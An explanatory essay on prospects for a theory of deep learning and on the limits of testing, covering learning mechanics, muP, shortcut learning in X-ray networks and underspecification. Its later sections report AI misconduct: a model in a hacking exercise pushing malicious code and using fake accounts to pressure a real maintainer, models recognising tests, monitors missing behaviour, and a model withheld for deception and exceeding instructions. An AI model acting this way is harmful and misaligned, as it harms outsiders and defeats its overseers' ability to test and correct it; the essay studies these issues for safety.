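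Researchers can have complete information about a system and still be unable to explain it. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, presents networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as difficult test cases for anyone who hopes to explain networks fully. Similarly, physicists had the right equations for air for more than half a century before they could use them to explain how a wing works.

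Thermodynamics succeeded because an engineer can ignore individual molecules and work with a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Nguyen argues that deep learning lacks such clear levels of description. When a network behaves oddly, researchers often don't know whether to look for the cause in single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. Whether a theory emerges depends largely on whether researchers find quantities that play a role like that of temperature.

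Each generation of deep learning models also brings new abilities and new failures for theorists to explain. This may matter less than it seems, since a theory can hold across many designs. Steam engines changed a great deal between Newcomen and Carnot, but Carnot's limit on efficiency applied to all of them because it did not depend on the design.

Steam engines and machine learning may differ more in their incentives. Mine owners and shipowners paid for coal, so they had good reason to want a more efficient engine. Nguyen suggests that scaling has reduced the need for explanation in AI. Developers once had to invent a better algorithm to get better results, which took some understanding. Now they can often get better results by adding data and computation. These improvements are easier to predict than the outcome of a research project, so a company that has to choose may reasonably buy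 more chips instead of funding research.

Computation is expensive, and each further reduction in loss takes far more of it than the last, so developers have a growing reason to look for savings. DeepMind found large savings with Chinchilla by measuring how loss depends on model size and the amount of training data, without explaining why. Careful experiments may therefore be useful well before any theory is, as Rahimi and Recht had argued.

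Nguyen also regards the present imbalance as specific to deep learning, not common to all AI. Researchers could trace every step of early AI programs, which followed explicit rules, but these programs failed outside narrow settings. Later statistical methods had guarantees about their performance on new data, but they did not reliably improve as the models grew. Deep learning overtook both because it performed better, as one would expect in a field that selects for performance.

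Nguyen argues that this way of making progress fails when people need to know what a powerful system will never do. A developer who selects models by their scores has no score for situations nobody has thought to test.

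## Can there be a scientific theory of deep learning?

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that parts of such a theory already exist. The theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would describe how gradients move a network's parameters during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects. It is meant to predict averages and other coarse quantities, such as the loss, and would not explain how a particular trained model produces its outputs. Classical generalisation bounds, by contrast, give worst-case guarantees.

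Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity, not hidden information. Engineers wrote the rule by which a network learns and can record every weight and gradient, but an enormous number of parameters affect one another as they change, and nobody has found a simple description of the data's structure. Engineers design a process that produces the model, and Daniel Kunin, a co-author, said in Imbue's *learning mechanics*, an interview about the paper, that their choices "don't directly go into the final product".

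Thermodynamics shows that a system's complexity need not prevent a theory of it, but it doesn't show that neural networks follow similarly simple laws. Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that they do.

| Kind of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear functions | The hydrogen atom |
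| Limits in which a large system becomes simpler | Infinitely wide networks | The ideal gas law |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Scaling laws | Kepler's laws |
| Settings whose effects theorists can separate | Learning rate and width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
| Behaviour that very different systems share | Similar features in different networks | Different materials that behave alike near a phase change |

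The solvable cases can be very small. Suppose a two-layer network without nonlinear functions has to learn separate connections between inputs and outputs. For each connection it multiplies two weights, and training has to bring their product a to the right strength s. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product grows at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then speeds up, and slows again near s. If a starts at 0.001, a connection of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04 units of time, and one of strength 1 after 3.45. The network learns strong connections first. It learns each one fairly suddenly after a long period of slow growth, even though the equation is smooth.

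Researchers observed some laws of deep learning before theorists derived them. When a classifier finishes training, its last hidden layer produces nearly the same activations for all training images of the same class, and the average activations for each class are equally far apart. With three classes, these averages form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have since shown that this arrangement minimises the usual loss when training also includes a small penalty on large weights.

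The evidence for shared behaviour is striking but harder to interpret. Image generators of different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. Language and vision models also seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this apparent convergence depends heavily on which measure of similarity researchers choose.

### Very wide networks

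Training hardly changes the weights of some very wide networks, and the reason for this lazy training is simple arithmetic. Take a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose weights start at random with a size of about 1:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

At the start of training, the contributions of the N units have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N. Dividing by √N keeps the output from growing with N.

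Now suppose that training has to change the output by 1, and that it shifts each unit's contribution by δ in the helpful direction. These shifts do not cancel, so the output changes by N × δ/√N, or √N δ, and δ only has to be 1/√N. With 10,000 units each contribution shifts by 0.01, and with a million units by 0.001. The effects that make training nonlinear are of size δ² for each unit, so they add up to about N × δ²/√N, which is again 1/√N. They vanish as the network gets wider, leaving

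f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting parameters and ∇f for the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. This model is still nonlinear in the input x but linear in the parameters, so training it is a form of linear regression. Everything depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the network's output for x. In the lazy limit, the kernel is fixed before training begins, so theorists can calculate the error the network will make on new data. These calculations reproduce double descent and some scaling laws.

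The drawback is that the network learns no features. Its hidden units respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, when their weights were random. Training changes only how the network combines those responses. Such networks can need far more data than ordinary ones.

Dividing the output by N instead of √N gives a different limit. If each of the N contributions shifts by δ, the output changes by N × δ/N = δ. However wide the network is, changing the output by about 1 then requires each contribution to shift by about 1, which is as large as the contribution itself. The nonlinear effects no longer vanish, and the hidden units adapt to the data. Theorists call this rich training, and they can still simplify it by tracking the distribution of the units instead of each unit.

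The two kinds of training also occur in networks of ordinary size. Chizat and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeated. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When the output was multiplied by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved. A large multiplier lets tiny changes in the weights have a large effect on the output, as great width does in the first limit.

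The lazy limit is therefore a poor model of how networks learn features, but it may describe some stages of training well. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. Many theorists regard a real network as an approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. On this view, limiting a network's size saves computation but generally makes the network worse. According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit of finite size that nobody could obtain another way would refute this view.

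### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

Engineers call the step size η the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if it is too large and wastes computation if it is too small. Engineers usually find a good value by training the model many times with different values, but this is impractical for the largest models, and the best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one.

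To see why, suppose a hidden unit adds up N inputs of size about 1. The adaptive optimisers used to train language models move each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. Because these moves all push the sum in the same direction, one step changes it by about ηN. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 inputs, the change is 1. With 10,000 inputs it is 10, enough to swamp the unit's previous output. Adversarial examples work in the same way, since many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the sum.

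Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, corrects for this by writing the learning rate as

η = η₀ · N^c

and choosing the exponent c separately for each type of layer, so that a training step has about the same effect at every width. For the hidden layer in this example, c is −1. If a rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rate for a width of 8,192 should be 0.000125. The method also sets the scale of the starting weights and the output.

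The exponents come from the theory of wide networks. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed that, in their framework, any scaling that keeps training stable and changes the network leads to either lazy or rich training. A developer who wants the network to learn features therefore needs rich training, which μP provides.

When transformers were trained on Wikipedia text under the standard method, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but under μP it stayed nearly constant. In 2022, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model outperformed the published model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

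*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, calls μP a notable exception to deep learning theory's lack of practical results, but adds that engineers could have found the method by experiment or with a simple toy model, as the calculation above suggests. Days later, the same reviewer partly recanted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had thought μP was the work of one brilliant person, but then learned that it built on years of research into how signals pass through wide random networks. That research had progressed step by step and led to predictions that held up in practice.

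The second view seems fairer, since a result is often easy to derive once somebody has found it. But the theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not by itself determine how wide a real one must be before its best learning rate stabilizes. Simon and colleagues report that later work has only begun to explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

Theory also helps developers adjust the learning rate when they change the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. For adaptive optimisers, theorists argue that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. A developer who quadruples the batch would double the rate instead of quadrupling it.

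### Training at the edge of stability

The learning rate η also limits how sharply curved a valley gradient descent can settle in. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows once λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, and after 50 steps the parameter is within 0.6% of its original distance from the minimum. At 210, the factor is −1.1, so each step crosses the minimum and lands farther away, and after 50 steps the distance is 117 times what it was at the start.

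Training tends to carry networks right up to this limit, though one might expect engineers to stay well below it. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found this in the 2021 experiments that cast doubt on the smoothing account of batch normalisation. It happened in three network designs at several learning rates, and the loss still fell over the longer run.

The networks do not diverge because a real loss is not a fixed parabola. Its curvature changes from place to place, and large swings push the parameters towards flatter places. A loss with two parameters is enough to show this:

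L(x, y) = 50yx² + 2.5(y − 2.2)²

The curvature in the x direction is 100y. The lowest point is at x = 0 and y = 2.2, where the curvature is 220, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 cannot settle there. Its steps are

x → (1 − y)x

y → y + 0.05(2.2 − y) − 0.5x²

If x is close to zero, y climbs towards 2.2. Once y passes 2, x starts to swing from side to side, and the swings grow. But the last term lowers y whichever side x is on, and it grows with the square of the swing. If x starts at 0.01 and y at 2, the curvature climbs to about 214 while the swings grow. The swings peak at about 0.27 as the curvature falls back through 200. The curvature then drops to about 189 while the swings shrink, and it gradually settles at 200. From then on, x alternates between 0.141 and −0.141, and the two forces on y cancel exactly.

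Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that something similar happens in real networks. The effect depends on the third derivatives of the loss, which measure how its curvature changes. Cohen and colleagues later averaged out the swings and found that the remaining path is a smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. For several optimisers, this closely predicts the course of training in realistic networks. A higher learning rate therefore leads the network towards flatter solutions as well as speeding up training.

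This result comes closest of the three to what physicists would call an explanation, because it starts from a measured regularity, identifies the mechanism and predicts the path in detail. Theorists have proved that curvature rises in deep linear networks, but nobody has yet explained the rise quantitatively in realistic ones. The most complete results are for training on all the data at once, whereas engineers usually train on small random batches.

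### The case against a theory

The simplest objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the successes that most need explaining are recent, that theorists can now check their ideas quickly with cheap experiments, and that many more people are working on the problem. They add that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

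Past failure therefore does not settle the matter, but more time and more people do not guarantee success. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun was only about 20 million years old. His physics was competent, but he did not know about nuclear fusion, and more work with the same ideas would not have corrected his answer. Deep learning theory may also lack an essential idea.

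A commenter on the blog post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* defends the field's slow progress by arguing that a theory explains only tiny fractions of what people observe until it reaches a "critical mass". That may be true, but an unsuccessful theory would look the same early on, so a theory needs to make some correct predictions before it reaches that point.

Another objection is that theorists understand only toy models, which are very different from language models. Simon and colleagues accept that it will take considerable time to develop a theory that covers language models. They argue that "local theories", which explain one part of the system well enough to be useful, can help in the meantime. Besides μP, their examples include new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data.

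*Quick Paper Review* finds these applications weak for a paper with such a confident title. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models, and the reviewer complains that the field mostly explains facts people already knew. The reviewer also argues that toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, have been more productive, since they led to sparse autoencoders. That comparison counts against elaborate mathematics, but it also shows that toy models can lead to tools for large models.

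Sceptics also say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of gradients and curvature cannot describe it. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. Each level needs its own science, and they hope the lower-level sciences will support the higher-level ones.

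I think this objection is largely right about the title of their paper, but it doesn't undermine the research. Even with a theory that predicted every loss curve perfectly, an auditor would not know what a particular model had learned to do. The reviewer makes the same point and concludes that learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning as a whole, even if it met its own goals. Still, a theory of training should be able to help explain some high-level surprises. For example, when fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model broadly harmful, part of the puzzle is why training produces the broad solution when a narrow one also exists.

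Some critics would rather have a theory of data. No method can learn from completely arbitrary data, so networks must succeed because real text and images share some structure, and nobody knows exactly what that structure is. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* suggests that the missing part of the explanation lies in the data, because theories of the learning process have become sophisticated but still explain little about the best language models.

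Simon and colleagues answer that a theory has to cover both the data and the way a model learns from them, and they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. The reviewer agrees, noting that a rock learns nothing from any data, so the learner must matter too. Both are necessary, but needing a theory of data is a large concession. If the structure of language turns out to have no short description, a theory of training might explain how networks learn without predicting what they learn from real text.

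The last objection is that people need not try to understand AI because it will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that human oversight of AI requires a theory people can follow. The reviewer considers this their weakest response, mainly because of doubts about how useful the present work is. The claim that breakthroughs will come from people working with AI is also a forecast about AI's abilities, which change quickly. But the objection is about who will find a theory, not whether one exists. If an AI system found it, people would still want to check it before relying on it for safety.

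### Many partial theories

A scientific theory of deep learning may turn out to be a collection of limited theories. In a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) draws on philosophers of science who hold that theories are typically partial and apply only in particular circumstances. On this view, an idealised theory is acceptable. But when theorists prove results about idealised networks without saying what anyone should observe in a real one, no experiment can show that the theory is wrong.

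Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers derive a "signature" from each idea, a pattern that should appear in real networks if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. One example is lazy training. If it carries over to real networks, their early training should closely match the linear approximation, and the match should improve with width and fade as the features change. Lee and colleagues compared the two on image networks in 2019 and found that they matched early in training.

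The paper also considers the worry that researchers might adjust such targeted tests, even unconsciously, until they confirm a favourite idea. It recommends control experiments in which the idea predicts that the pattern will be absent. Controls help, but researchers would guard against this bias better if they also published the prediction before running the experiment.

*From Approximation to Emergence* likewise describes the current theory as "plural rather than unified by a single theorem". It asks theorists to state what each theory explains, what it assumes and where it stops applying. The three results above meet this standard fairly well. μP, for example, gives a rule for how a learning rate should change with width. It assumes that the network is wide enough and does not predict what the network will learn.

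Mathematicians outside the field have also taken an interest. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist and professor at the University of Toronto, decided in July 2026 to join OpenAI. He regards AI safety as the most important issue of our time and a machine-learning laboratory as the best place to work on it, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026). In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, an essay for TIME that November, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way".

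Precision helps make a theory testable. Researchers could test the original explanation of batch normalisation because they could turn it into a quantity and measure it. The theorem that limits a network's error to 1,490 percentage points above its training error is rigorous, but it rules nothing out because error cannot exceed 100%. A useful theory must also include falsifiable claims about real networks.

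### A prediction that would count

Simon and colleagues describe such a test themselves. Before anyone trains the models, a theory of scaling laws should predict the exponents that determine how fast the loss falls with more data or larger models. They write that no existing framework can do this reliably in realistic settings. They expect a theory of training to solve this and their other open problems within the next decade.

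Two of the theories from 2026 differ enough for an experiment to distinguish them. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141, so a hundred times as much text should cut the avoidable loss by 48%. Liu and Gore's exponent is one third for any text, which would mean a cut of 78%.

Researchers could choose several kinds of text with different statistics, such as legal documents, computer code and children's stories, and publish a predicted exponent for each before training large models on it. They would also have to specify in advance the range of model sizes and training lengths each prediction covers, because the exponent may change during training, as Liu and Gore suggest.

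If one method predicted the exponents for all these texts at the scale of current language models, sceptics could no longer say that the theory only explains what people already know. The theory would still not meet the reviewer's stronger standard, which also requires it to explain why overparameterised networks generalise and why particular designs work, and to predict which features a network will learn. If theorists in 2036 can still calculate exponents only after someone has measured them, the forecast in the title of Simon and colleagues' paper will look much too confident.

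## Does it matter in practice that the science lags behind?

People often rely on things that nobody can fully explain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved metformin, now a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, in 1994, and researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. The agency didn't need to know the mechanism because trials had shown that the drug worked. Developers can test a neural network in the same way, and far more cheaply, by running it on thousands of new examples.

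Testing can replace explanation only if the tests resemble the conditions of use and people can notice and fix what goes wrong. The makers of thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957, had not properly tested it in pregnancy, and it harmed thousands of babies before its withdrawal in 1961.

Even a realistic trial provides little information about rare failures. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model that handles ten million requests a day could pass such a trial and still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests come from the same source as the later requests, which is often untrue.

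### A network that recognised the hospital

A network's test score can overstate how well it will read chest X-rays from other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested networks on 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

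Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. In the combined test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without it. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above the NIH, therefore gives an AUC of about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

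A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was a strong clue, but most parts of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

Relying on such clues is called shortcut learning. The network uses a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but may not predict it where the network will be used. To test for this, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of each group had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

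| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the familiar test, but it did no better in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, though the rise in the third column is clear.

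The original network was not necessarily worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana is in line with its performance on patients from a single hospital. The 0.931 was misleading because it partly reflected the network's ability to recognise the hospital.

Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on X-rays. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then score well at every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

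The same problem returned when researchers built networks to detect COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Training on X-rays from a single region did not prevent such losses. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found poor accuracy on new sources and suggested that networks were picking up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. In 2024, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* reported that researchers still often test such networks only on patients from the population used for training.

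### Equal scores, different behaviour

Using the hospital as a cue raised the pneumonia network's score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different problem, in which the data don't favor one solution over another. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

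A model with two weights shows this. Suppose its two inputs are always equal to each other and to the correct output. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it is perfect whenever the weights add up to 1. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.3, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones.

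The random starting point alone determines which of the two models the developer gets, and no test on data of this kind can distinguish them. But if the sensor that supplies the second input breaks and reads zero, one model predicts 80% of the right value and the other 20%.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained copies of each model that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data. The stress tests included comparing accuracy across groups of patients, adding noise to images, and changing a detail of an input that should not affect the answer. In every application, some copies did better than others on these tests, whereas a flaw that the data forced on the models should have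 harmed all the copies alike.

A developer who has tested one trained model therefore cannot assume that another, trained in the same way, will behave the same in new conditions. If several models are equally accurate on ordinary tests, the developer can choose the one that performs best in new conditions without losing accuracy, but must first devise the right stress test. Defences against adversarial examples, by contrast, usually reduce accuracy.

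### When the model recognises the test

Decisions about releasing the most capable language models depend largely on tests of behaviour, because no theory can predict how a new model will act and methods for reading its internal activity are not yet reliable enough to settle the decision. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe such tests as the main evidence for safety cases, structured arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

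In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

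AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added to the model's notes as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often attacked in situations where they also said that doing so would harm real people.

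A safety test made up of direct questions could therefore have passed models that went on to attack. This partly resembles underspecification, since good answers do not determine what a model will do during a long task, but these models differ in much more than their random seeds. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they lacked the information about the training process to check this.

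They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less. This may not reflect progress, because the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs.

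Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better intentions or were better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Counting attacks in more tests of the same kind cannot settle the question, because both explanations predict the same result.

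Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its own actions as fabricated, so it might have behaved better in a real exercise. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor safeguard. In its answers about the real maintainer, Mythos 5 sometimes treated the year, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

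Researchers running drug trials often don't tell patients whether they are taking the drug, because knowing can affect the result. It is harder to keep a language model from recognising a test. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether 746 records of chats and computer tasks came from tests or real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

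This measures what models can do when asked, and they may not use the ability otherwise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 models with public weights, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured. Recognising a test may often be harmless, but a developer would have to show this for each new model.

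### A release that testing stopped

Testing can prevent a bad release even without any theory. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). That would have given it more opportunities to exceed its instructions before anyone noticed.

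OpenAI did not need to know why training had produced this behaviour to decide against the release. Failing an honesty test is fairly strong evidence of dishonesty, because a model that recognised the test would have had more reason to hide deception than to display it. Passing is weaker evidence of honesty, especially if the developer keeps changing a model until it passes. If each flawed version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%.

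Some failures also appear only after testing ends. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release and continuous monitoring than on tests beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a gradual process in which the company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely in internal use, and adds further protections for public release.

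Monitoring makes failures easier to see, but it can still miss some. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Companies also cannot always correct a failure. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

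Outside testing before release can also depend on the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic for the first time released a model without giving it to AISI beforehand. AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in the simulated exercises it reported in October, after the release.

### What could understanding add to safety?

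Better testing is the easiest improvement to make now, and it doesn't require anyone to explain how a model works. It would have revealed that the pneumonia network's score of 0.931 was inflated, and comparing several separately trained copies of a model can expose underspecification.

A theory of training could help developers prevent faults instead of finding them afterwards. The experiment with artificial pneumonia rates suggests a rough rule that a network relies more on the hospital when the hospital better predicts the diagnosis. A good theory would turn this rule into a prediction developers could use when choosing their data. It might also let them foresee that fine-tuning on insecure code will make a model misbehave elsewhere. But where training is underspecified, the theory could predict only a range of possible models, and someone would still have to examine the model that training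 produced.

An account of how a trained model works would help with that examination, because it could separate explanations that predict the same behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

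If that method worked reliably on Claude models, it could help settle the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but the evidence so far is limited. An AUC of 0.7 means the classifier ranks a random test prompt below a random real one 30% of the time, and Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had put the behaviour into the model themselves.

For a network that reads X-rays, better tests would probably improve safety more than either kind of explanation, because doctors can compare its answers with later diagnoses. A language model that can detect when it is being tested is a harder case. More realistic tests would help, but as models get better at detecting them, developers will increasingly need evidence from inside the model.

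### The costs of waiting

If American regulators had insisted on knowing how metformin works, patients in the United States would have gone without it for more than thirty years. Delaying the use of neural networks can do harm too. A hospital with no radiologist on duty might benefit from an imperfect network if it has tested the network on its own patients. Waiting can also slow understanding, since researchers need working systems to study. Carnot explained engines that were already in use, and AISI learned about Mythos 5's motivated reasoning, a tendency to favour conclusions that let it continue its task, by studying the existing model.

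A developer that waits alone may also lose ground to others. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described this as a competitive disadvantage. It was arguing for shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past an agreed level of ability. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but the problem it describes is real. If one company pauses and the others do not, the pause may do little to reduce overall risk.

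These costs are a stronger argument for going ahead when mistakes are visible and reversible. A hospital can switch off a network that misses too many cases. But an agent that works for hours on the open internet can do harm before anyone reads its reasoning, and the reasoning may show no sign of the harm. OpenAI wants the first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal does not yet specify a threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.
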